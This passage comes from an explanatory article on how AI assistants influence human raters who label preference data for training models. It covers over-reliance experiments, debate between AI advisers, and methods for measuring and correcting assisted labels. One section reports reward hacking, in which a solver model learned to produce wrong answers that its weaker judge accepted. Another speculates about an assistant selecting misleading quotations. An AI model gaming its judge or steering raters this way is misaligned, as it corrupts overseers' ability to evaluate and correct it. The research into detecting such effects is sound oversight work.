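To find out which kind of help works best, Jain and colleagues had also compared nine kinds of assistance with an unassisted group, using different raters for each. The table shows results for the 280 low-confidence sentences. These figures are for individual raters, so they differ from the majority-vote figures above.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
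|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two cases for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The 45 per cent is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row. Verdicts with reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. The harm is over-reliance, since raters did worse with the AI's help than they would have alone. It occurred even though the researchers warned raters in several places that the AI could be mistaken, and adding the AI's confidence score didn't prevent it. In a separate test, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay for reaching 80 per cent accuracy, and the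 over-reliance remained.

Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that a rater who sees only a useful passage can draw the right conclusion from it even if the assistant that found it drew the wrong one. The software also checked that every quotation matched its source word for word, so the assistant couldn't invent evidence, although it could leave some out. An assistant that deliberately selected misleading passages might do much more harm.

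Raters spent more time on each sentence with any kind of assistance than with none, and the most time when they had only the search results.

A developer might still prefer to show raters verdicts if the assistant were right more often than it was on these difficult sentences. If the rates in the table stayed the same, raters who saw verdicts and reasoning would be more accurate than those who saw only quotations once the assistant was right about 74 per cent of the time. Above about 76 per cent, the assistant's own verdicts would be more accurate than either group's. The real thresholds would differ, since easier sentences would help the raters too. Even so, if the assistant is reliable enough for its verdicts to be worth showing, it may well be able to make the decision without a rater.

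The best form of help also changed as raters gained experience. In the later round, unassisted raters judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 per cent in the first. Of the 280 difficult ones, they judged 74.1 per cent correctly. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference, perhaps because practised raters could find good evidence themselves. Showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score together reduced accuracy to 70.0 per cent. A developer who tested an assistant on new raters and then left it in place could make those raters' later work worse.

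### When the AI is already better

Other experiments also suggest that adding a person often fails to improve on a good AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) discusses a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

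In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People answered 55 per cent correctly by themselves, and 71 per cent after talking to a language model that answered 75 per cent correctly. The model helped them a lot, but they would have done slightly better by always copying its answer.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had more time and access to the web. Each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. The freelancers were right 74 per cent of the time, or 73 per cent if they also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they investigate. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of those suggestions were likely to help.

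Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also got 73 per cent right. The group was small and its results varied widely, but two of its members did better than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment.

The freelancers' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. If a rater sees the assistant's answer before looking for evidence, the search may be a weak check on that answer.

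These results seem to conflict with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on general-knowledge questions when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suggest that successful participants often gave their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't.

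That strategy in effect routes by the person's confidence instead of the AI's. It can work well, but only while people know things that the model doesn't. The fact-checker in Jain's experiments used a 2024 model. Newer models are far more capable, so an ordinary crowd worker can probably correct them on fewer factual questions.

### Why independent errors matter

A second judge adds information only where their errors differ from the first judge's. Suppose two checkers each label 1,000 sentences as true or false, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. How much the second checker adds depends on how often they make the same mistakes:

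| | Independent errors | Second checker copies the first half the time | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 | 800 |
| They disagree | 320 | 160 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| Accuracy when they agree | 94% | 86% | 80% |

If the checkers' errors are independent, the developer can trust most of the labels on which they agree and investigate the 320 on which they disagree. A third independent checker with the same accuracy would settle 256 of those correctly, bringing the number of correct labels to 896. If the checkers share every error, they never disagree, so nothing prompts the developer to call in a third checker and 200 wrong labels go unnoticed.

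The second checker is 80 per cent accurate in every column, so testing each checker separately wouldn't reveal the problem. An assistant that both checkers consult can cause this problem even if it makes each of them more accurate. In Jain's experiment, routing worked because people's errors differed enough from the AI's. As the AI became less confident, its accuracy fell faster than theirs.

Adding more AI judges may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 audit of AI judges, tested panels of copies of one model. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 1 would mean fully shared errors. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

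*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. A person who is less accurate than any of these systems could still catch errors that all of them miss, but not by simply following their advice.

### Debate between AI advisers

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, reasoning that a lie should be harder to defend than to expose. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in an answer, because the opposing debater has a reason to point it out.

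The evidence on whether debate helps judges is mixed. According to the review in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates did not help people in early reading-comprehension experiments. Debate worked better when the debaters could consult a text that the judge couldn't see, and its benefits were inconsistent otherwise.

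In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, debate, which showed raters two opposing fact-checks, avoided over-reliance but left them no more accurate overall than raters without help. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. The two fact-checks also contained twice as much text as the next longest form of assistance, and some raters may have ignored them.

Debate improved accuracy in two other studies. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Their accuracy on disputed factual claims rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a discussion with a single AI adviser. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in total on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Accuracy rose from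 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with a single adviser. The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

In both studies, the researchers assigned the single adviser a side regardless of which was correct, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A developer would be unlikely to choose such an unreliable assistant. The detailed results from Rahman and colleagues imply that people were right about 84 per cent of the time after hearing a correct adviser and 37 per cent after hearing an incorrect one. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, an adviser that was right more than about 70 per cent of the time would have led to better judgements than debate did.

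Debate may be more useful as protection against an assistant's mistakes. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those participants did better on questions the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. A developer might accept a small or uncertain average benefit if the assistant's rare mistakes were especially harmful.

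Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judged debates better than individuals. When they combined the votes of people who had each judged a debate alone, accuracy was 62.5 per cent, or 65.3 per cent with votes weighted by confidence. In a separate condition, people discussed the question after judging the debate, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Most of the benefit of a group seems to have come from combining independent votes.

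Results for AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall was not statistically significant. The researchers also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts, after instructing some to start with true beliefs and others with false ones. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1 per cent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 per cent of the time.

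Debate can also help during training, when a model has many chances to discover what fools its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver increasingly produced wrong answers that the judge accepted. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions in a separate role, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward.

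This result required limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. A human judge might be less impressed by length, but might also stop reading.

### Questions without a correct answer

All these experiments used questions with correct answers, so the judges could be scored. The question about the job and the ageing father depends partly on values, and that part has no correct answer, so nobody can score over-reliance there.

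Jain and colleagues acknowledge that reliable reference labels may not exist for questions such as moral reasoning. Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgements among the tasks that most need methods like debate, but they tested their own methods on mathematics.

Routing by confidence transfers badly to such questions. Suppose an AI picks B in 48 of 50 runs. Its confidence is 96 per cent, so the system records B without asking anyone, even though 60 per cent of raters would choose A when working alone. The confidence score measures how consistently the AI picks B, not how many people agree. A developer could try to predict people's choices instead, but would first need many unassisted judgements to learn from.

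Quotations can still correct a factual mistake behind a value judgement, as in the example of the law on leave. But an assistant can also influence a value judgement with accurate quotations. It might quote research on loneliness among older people or on how career breaks affect earnings, and each would draw attention to a different side of the choice. Jain and colleagues found that quotations did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong about a fact, but this doesn't establish that selective evidence is harmless in value judgements.

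Debate would at least show the rater both sides. But the hope that honest arguments will beat dishonest ones doesn't apply when both debaters are telling the truth and disagree about what matters. The more eloquent debater might then win for reasons unrelated to the rater's values. For factual tasks, Elasky's results suggest requiring a critic that judges better than the rater. That requirement wouldn't help here, because nobody can define "better" without choosing whose values to use.

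The argument for independence transfers more easily, because disagreement about values is worth recording. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small study in which four reviewers read the same AI critique of a research paper and then gave the paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are similar, at 5.25 and 5.75, but the reviewers who read the AI critique disagreed much less.

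With one paper and so few reviewers, the difference could easily be due to chance. The shared critique might also have corrected some of the reviewers' mistakes. But if the scores were meant to show how much experts disagreed about the paper's merits, an editor who saw only the assisted scores would not know that one reviewer had thought it poor and another very good.

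## How to measure and limit the assistant's share

Asking raters is an unreliable way to measure how far an assistant influenced a label, because they often misremember where a judgement came from and can misjudge it at the time too. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote with an AI that offered one sentence at a time. When the AI imitated a sample of the person's earlier writing, people felt more ownership of the text, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, but took about five percentage points more of it from the AI. A developer who relied on those feelings to estimate the AI's share would have wrongly concluded that it had gone down.

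*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice in conversation, separates three outcomes: what people think of the AI, whether they recognise its influence, and how much their decisions change. Measuring the change in decisions requires an experiment or a record made at the time.

### Withholding the panel at random

A developer can hide the panel from a random group of raters and compare their labels with everyone else's. For the question about the job and the ageing father, 60 per cent of raters choose A without a panel, 82 per cent when the panel recommends A and 33 per cent when it recommends B. The panel shifts the result by 22 percentage points towards A or 27 towards B.

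Shifts this large are easy to detect. The number of labels needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing A in the two groups. The 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Detecting a change from 60 to 82 per cent takes about 63 labels per group. A change from 60 to 65 takes about 1,470, and one from 60 to 55 about 1,530, so a developer who wants to detect a five-point shift needs roughly 1,500 labels per group. The number rises if each rater supplies many labels, because one person's labels tend to resemble each other.

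Pooling many pairs can hide the effect. If every pair were like this one and the panel recommended A half the time, raters with the panel would choose A 57.5 per cent of the time, close to the 60 per cent without it. The developer should instead compare how often each group's choices match the recommendation, which in this example is 50 per cent without the panel and 74.5 per cent with it. This requires running the assistant on the unassisted group's pairs too and storing the recommendations it would have shown. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call a tool run this way "silently deployed".

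The main weakness of this method is that raters change as they use the assistant. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They separate several effects, which these invented figures illustrate:

| Rater's experience of the panel | Agreement with its recommendation |
|---|---|
| Has never seen it | 50% |
| Sees it for the first time | 68% |
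| Has seen it on every pair so far | 75% |
| Saw it on every earlier pair, but not this one | 56% |

The panel raises raters' agreement with it by 18 points at first and by another 7 as they get used to it, for a total of 25. Raters who lose the panel still agree with it 6 points more than raters who never had it, perhaps because their own judgments have moved closer to its output. If a developer switches the panel on and off from pair to pair, the same people supply both sets of labels, so the comparison is closer to 75 against 56, and the panel's effect looks like 19 points instead of 25. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) also finds that the way an experiment assigns cases to decision-makers can lead it to underestimate the effect of assistance.

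Wang and Baiocchi solve this by giving some people the tool throughout and others never, while the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. This separates the effects, but the estimates are less precise for a given number of people. Their method also assumes that the assistant stays the same throughout, so it wouldn't work if the assistant were updated partway through. *AnnoABSA* (2026) used a simpler design to test annotation speed, in which eight annotators worked with suggestions on one day and without them on another, in varying order. This design needs few people, but a taste they pick up on the first day could carry over to the second.

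Withholding the panel costs little money, but the unassisted group may do worse on factual pairs. If those pairs have known answers, the same experiment can measure how much accuracy is lost. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows that randomising who sees a recommendation is enough to identify the difference in error rates between people alone and people with AI.

A display threshold can sometimes replace randomisation. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI that flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 per cent. Those who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48 per cent of the findings it rated between 60 and 65 per cent, but 20 per cent of those it rated between 55 and 59. The AI was almost equally confident about both sets of findings, so the flag probably explains much of the difference. This method measures influence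 only near the threshold.

### Varying the recommendation

To find out how far someone could steer the labels, a developer needs to vary which answer the panel recommends. In the running example, the two recommendations lead to results 49 points apart. Raters who would pick the same answer either way don't affect this difference, while followers increase it and raters who defy the panel reduce it. The difference is therefore the share of followers minus the share of defiers. There could be 49 per cent followers and no defiers, or 55 per cent followers and 6 per cent defiers.

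A developer can vary the advice by running two assistants on every pair and, where they disagree, showing the rater one of the two recommendations at random. The developer loses little by doing this because the labels are still usable. But the estimate applies only to the disputed pairs, where raters are probably easier to sway. If the assistants also give reasons, the experiment measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the reasons.

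A developer could instead plant wrong advice, as Beck and colleagues did with emissions figures. This shows what happens when the assistant gets a clear case wrong, the kind of case on which two good assistants will rarely disagree. But it's harder to justify in paid production work than in a laboratory, because raters may lose pay or future contracts over mistakes the developer caused, and the wrong labels may end up in training.

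*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) offers a partial precedent for handling the deception. After a field experiment on 450 freelance annotators, the workers received an explanation and could withdraw their data, and one did. A developer who plants errors should also exclude the pairs containing them from pay decisions and training data. Telling raters beforehand that some advice will be wrong is more honest, but it may make them more careful than usual, so the experiment would understate their normal reliance on the assistant. Sincere disagreements between assistants avoid most of these problems, but only if the developer doesn't already know which assistant is right.

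### Judging before seeing the advice

A form can ask for a judgement, reveal the panel, then ask again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this as a standard method in research on AI advice and calculates reliance from the change between the two answers. If a rater first scores B at 5, sees the panel's 8 and settles on 7, they have moved two-thirds of the way to the advice, which gives the advice a weight of two-thirds. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated such weights for people making forecasts. They gave a single AI recommendation a weight of 0.55 or 0.65, depending on its source. When they saw two AI recommendations together, they gave their own first forecast a weight of only 0.35.

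A choice between A and B allows no intermediate answer, so the form should also record confidence or use a graded scale. It should offer "unsure" both before and after the AI advice. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without a financial incentive declined to judge 35 per cent of the time unaided and 1 per cent of the time with AI advice. A form that forced a choice at the first step would not record that difference.

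Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, meaning a design that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some people decided before seeing its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it and some had to click to see it. The table gives the share who found the right ingredient:

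| Assistance | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing, three versions combined | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse than they did unaided. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no evidence that deciding first works better than a delay. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without forcing, so people must have gained a little less from the AI's correct suggestions.

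Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, found a larger benefit from deciding first. They gave 130 people two well-known puzzles, including the Monty Hall problem. People solved 33 per cent without help, 49 per cent with ChatGPT available from the start and 67 per cent when they could answer before consulting it. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment couldn't detect over-reliance. People who answered first also used about twice as many prompts as people with immediate access. Answering first seems to have usefully increased the AI's share here, but a developer collecting opinions might not want that increase.

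Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

Answering first can also make people reluctant to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output reported 65 per cent of the findings it flagged, compared with 71 per cent for those who saw it immediately. After seeing the output, the first group changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5 per cent of those that disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than either group, so they were wrong to keep some of their first answers. With only 19 radiologists, the difference between 65 and 71 per cent is uncertain.

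A rater who changes an answer after the panel appears might have changed it anyway on reflection. The developer can check this by giving some raters a second look without the panel. Raters may also take less care with their first answers when they know advice is coming, so the developer can compare those answers with labels from people who never expect help.

Estimates vary for how much extra time people need if they judge before seeing advice. In *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), people took 9.9 seconds per decision when they judged first and 5.0 when they saw the advice immediately. The radiologists took about as long either way, with medians of 139 and 152 seconds. The extra time for a preference label may fall somewhere between, since raters spend most of their time reading the two answers and need to do that only once.

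### Logging what the rater saw

Each experiment depends on records that many projects don't keep. *AIANO* (2026) describes an annotation tool with a built-in language model. In its trial, 93.3 per cent of participants found the AI useful, but its developers did not record in detail how people used it. The editor that Zhang and colleagues built shows AI suggestions in grey and turns them black once the writer accepts them, so the text no longer shows which words came from the AI. The source of an assisted label is lost in the same way if nobody saves the panel.

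These fields would be enough for the methods described here:

| Field stored with the label | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The assistant's exact output, confidence and version | Comparing labels with the advice, and detecting the effect of updates |
| Whether the panel was visible, and how the system decided that | Separating random assignment from choices made for difficult pairs |
| When the panel appeared and when the rater answered | Knowing which answer came first |
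| First and final answers, including ties and "unsure" | Measuring changes |
| The rater's earlier exposure to the panel | Measuring habits and carry-over |

These fields have to stay with each label when the developer merges or sells the dataset. A log records what the rater saw, but not whether that affected the label.

Raters may also behave differently when they know someone will read the log. Almog's freelancers categorised images and could revise each answer after seeing an AI recommendation. When a human resources specialist could see how often they switched to the AI's answer, they switched 26.2 per cent of the time, down from 30.5 per cent, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They knew that the specialist had instructions to judge them only on expected accuracy. They still had reason to worry about how their use of AI would look, because when Almog later had workers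 rate one another, the workers penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer. A companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), removed the career incentives, and people still followed AI advice less when observed.

A developer could tell raters that a log exists but keep it from anyone who decides on their pay or contracts. Otherwise the log will show raters relying on the assistant less than they normally would, and their labels may be worse.

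### Correcting assisted labels with unassisted ones

Suppose 70 per cent of 100,000 assisted labels favour the answer with a concrete next step. The developer draws 2,000 of those pairs at random and has other raters judge them without the panel. On these pairs, 69 per cent of the assisted labels favour the next step, compared with 58 per cent of the unassisted ones. The panel seems to have added 11 points, and subtracting those from 70 gives a corrected figure of 59 per cent for the whole dataset. This is a better estimate than 58 because assisted labels favoured the next step slightly less often in the sample than in the whole dataset, and the correction accounts for that difference.

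Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. They developed it for predictions by a machine, and *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that it works because the sample and the full dataset come from the same population. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, extend it to training a language model with Direct Preference Optimization, the method that skips the reward model. Training minimises a loss, a number that is lower when the model fits the labels better. The correction has four steps:

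1. Calculate the loss on all the AI-labelled pairs.
2. On a smaller set of pairs with both AI and human labels, calculate the loss once with each kind of label. The difference estimates the distortion from the AI's bias.
3. If the answers in the smaller set came from a different model, give more weight to pairs that resemble the main dataset.
4. Subtract the estimated distortion from the main loss, and train on the result.

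In symbols, leaving out the weights:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI, all}} - \left(L_{\text{AI, reference}} - L_{\text{human, reference}}\right)$$

Xia and colleagues prove that their method requires fewer human labels when the AI disagrees with people less often. To test it, they flipped 40 per cent of the labels in existing datasets and restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. In a test on writing positive film reviews, a model trained with the method beat the starting model 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for ordinary training on the mixed labels and 96.1 per cent for training on entirely correct labels.

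But the flips were random, and an assistant's influence usually isn't random. The theory covers systematic bias, but these experiments did not test that case. In addition, GPT-4o mini supplied the "human" labels for the film reviews.

Using the method on assisted human labels raises further problems. Different raters, randomly assigned, have to supply the assisted and unassisted labels for each pair, which makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Every kind of pair needs a known chance of entering the reference set. If developers turn the panel off only for easy pairs, they learn nothing about its influence on hard ones. The assistant and the raters' habits also need to be the same in the reference set as in the main dataset.

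Above all, labels should be corrected towards unassisted ones only where the unassisted labels are the right target. They may be the right target for tone or values. But an assistant's evidence can make raters more accurate about facts, and correcting those labels towards unassisted ones would restore the raters' mistakes. The reference for factual claims should come from experts or checked evidence instead.

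Correction may not be worthwhile if the developer already has many unassisted labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined the use of AI labels to test hypotheses. Analyses that used only AI labels, or mixed them with human ones without correction, produced false positives 30 to 38 per cent of the time, when the target was 5 per cent. One correction method met the target with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000, however, using only the human labels gave the best balance between false positives and other errors. Training a reward model usually takes far more labels than testing a hypothesis, so correction may be more useful for reward models.

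### Chatbots that nobody declares

All these methods assume that raters without a panel work alone, but some may be consulting a chatbot in another window. *Crowd workers widely use LLMs for text production* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, used a language model to summarise text.

Estimates from 2025 vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a privacy survey and looked for people who copied the questions and pasted in answers. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found that about 9 per cent of 928 people on Prolific submitted text they could not have typed themselves.

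People admit to more AI use when asked about their general habits than when asked about the survey they are taking. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used language models in some of their survey work. None of the Prolific participants in Xu and Malkin's study admitted to using one in that survey itself, although they knew an admission would not affect their pay. Prolific's own study found little sign of chatbots in its surveys, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that the company has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detection tool.

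None of these figures measures how often people use a chatbot to choose between two answers. They may do this less often than they use one to write, since clicking is less work than writing a paragraph. Suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's survey did worse on a multiple-choice question that leading chatbots answered correctly, perhaps because they clicked carelessly without asking a chatbot. But chatbot use would also be harder to detect in preference labels, because a rater can photograph the screen, read the chatbot's verdict and click without pasting anything, which would look like an unassisted judgement in the platform's log.

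Hidden chatbot use in the unassisted group can make an assistant's influence look smaller than it is. Suppose 9 per cent of that group consults a chatbot that recommends A and sways them as much as the panel would. The group then chooses A 62 per cent of the time instead of 60, and the measured shift falls from 22 points to 20. If 83.7 per cent did so, the group would choose A about 78 per cent of the time, and the measured shift would fall to about 4 points.

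Blocking copy and paste doesn't reliably prevent people from using a language model. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used one, and 29.4 per cent gave useless or irrelevant answers. Speed is also a poor clue, since suspected users in the other groups took no less time than everyone else. A developer could have a random subset of the unassisted group work under supervision, without phones, and check whether their labels agree less with popular chatbots than the rest of the group's labels do. This is expensive, but it doesn't require identifying who used a chatbot.

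### What developers and vendors disclose

Little public information exists about assistance in preference labelling. Much of what outsiders know about the work behind OpenAI's models comes from leaks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on internal documents, that contractors read ChatGPT users' conversations to improve the models.

A week later, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One internal document forbids reviewers to use AI for their work, including Grammarly and AI translation. It also forbids AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and tells reviewers to look for an overall pattern instead. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it removes anyone it confirms has broken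 the rule. One contractor said they saw people using AI "all the time", but this anecdote can't establish how common the practice was.

These rules concern chatbots that raters bring themselves, so readers can't tell from them whether a developer's own form displays a critique or a recommended answer. Similarly, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) quotes Prolific's advertising for "100% human" participants, but a human participant can still copy an AI's verdict.

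Research papers sometimes disclose more. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) says in its AI-use statement that AI assistants did not generate any core data or labels. That could still be true if a person gave a label after reading an AI's suggestion. A useful disclosure would state what share of labels came from raters who had seen an assistant's output, what the output showed them, and how much it changed their answers. None of the documents described here gives those figures for a leading model's preference data.

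### A design for one preference dataset

Suppose a developer wants 40,000 preference labels on questions about work and family, and has 500 raters who will each judge 80 pairs. Two assistants evaluate every pair in advance, and the system stores both recommendations whether or not a rater will see one. It then assigns raters to groups at random:

| Group | Raters | Labels | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
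| No panel | 100 | 8,000 | The two answers only |
| Panel | 250 | 20,000 | The answers and a recommendation |
| Judge first | 50 | 4,000 | The answers, then a recommendation after a first choice |
| Panel added | 50 | 4,000 | No panel for 40 pairs, then a panel for 40 |
| Panel removed | 50 | 4,000 | A panel for 40 pairs, then none for 40 |

The no-panel group's 8,000 pairs are a random sample of the 20,000 that the panel group judges, so the developer has labels from both groups for those 8,000 pairs. If two labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.02, the no-panel group's 8,000 labels give as much information as about 3,100 independent ones, which is more than the 1,500 needed to detect a five-point shift. In the smaller groups, the developer can detect only larger effects.

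The panel shows the assistants' shared recommendation when they agree and one of their recommendations, picked at random, when they disagree. If they disagree on 15 per cent of pairs, the panel group supplies 3,000 labels for estimating how easily a recommendation steers raters, without anyone having to plant errors. Raters know from the start that the advice can be wrong, that the system records what they see, and that their employer won't use those records to judge them.

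The developer compares how often raters in the panel and no-panel groups agree with the recommendations, separately for facts, tone and values. The group that gains the panel shows whether its influence grows with use, and the group that loses it shows whether that influence continues afterward. The judge-first group shows which answers raters change after seeing the recommendations. Their first answers should resemble the no-panel group's labels if both groups are taking the same care. Thirty randomly chosen no-panel raters work under supervision to check for hidden chatbot use.

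For factual pairs, experts check a sample to see which group was more accurate, and the developer keeps the assistance if it helped. For tone and values, the developer sets aside 2,000 of the no-panel pairs for testing and uses the other 6,000 to correct the panel group's labels. The developer then trains one reward model on the corrected labels and another on the 6,000 unassisted labels alone, and uses whichever better predicts the unassisted test labels. Neither model should train on any label for the test pairs, including the panel group's.

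The developer would have needed most of the 40,000 labels anyway. If judging first doubled the time for a one-minute label, the 4,000 labels in that group would take about 67 extra hours. The second set of labels on the shared pairs, the supervised sessions and the expert checks would take more work. The developer could then publish the number of labels from each group, the assistants' versions, any relation between the assistants and the model being judged, and the measured shift for each kind of question.
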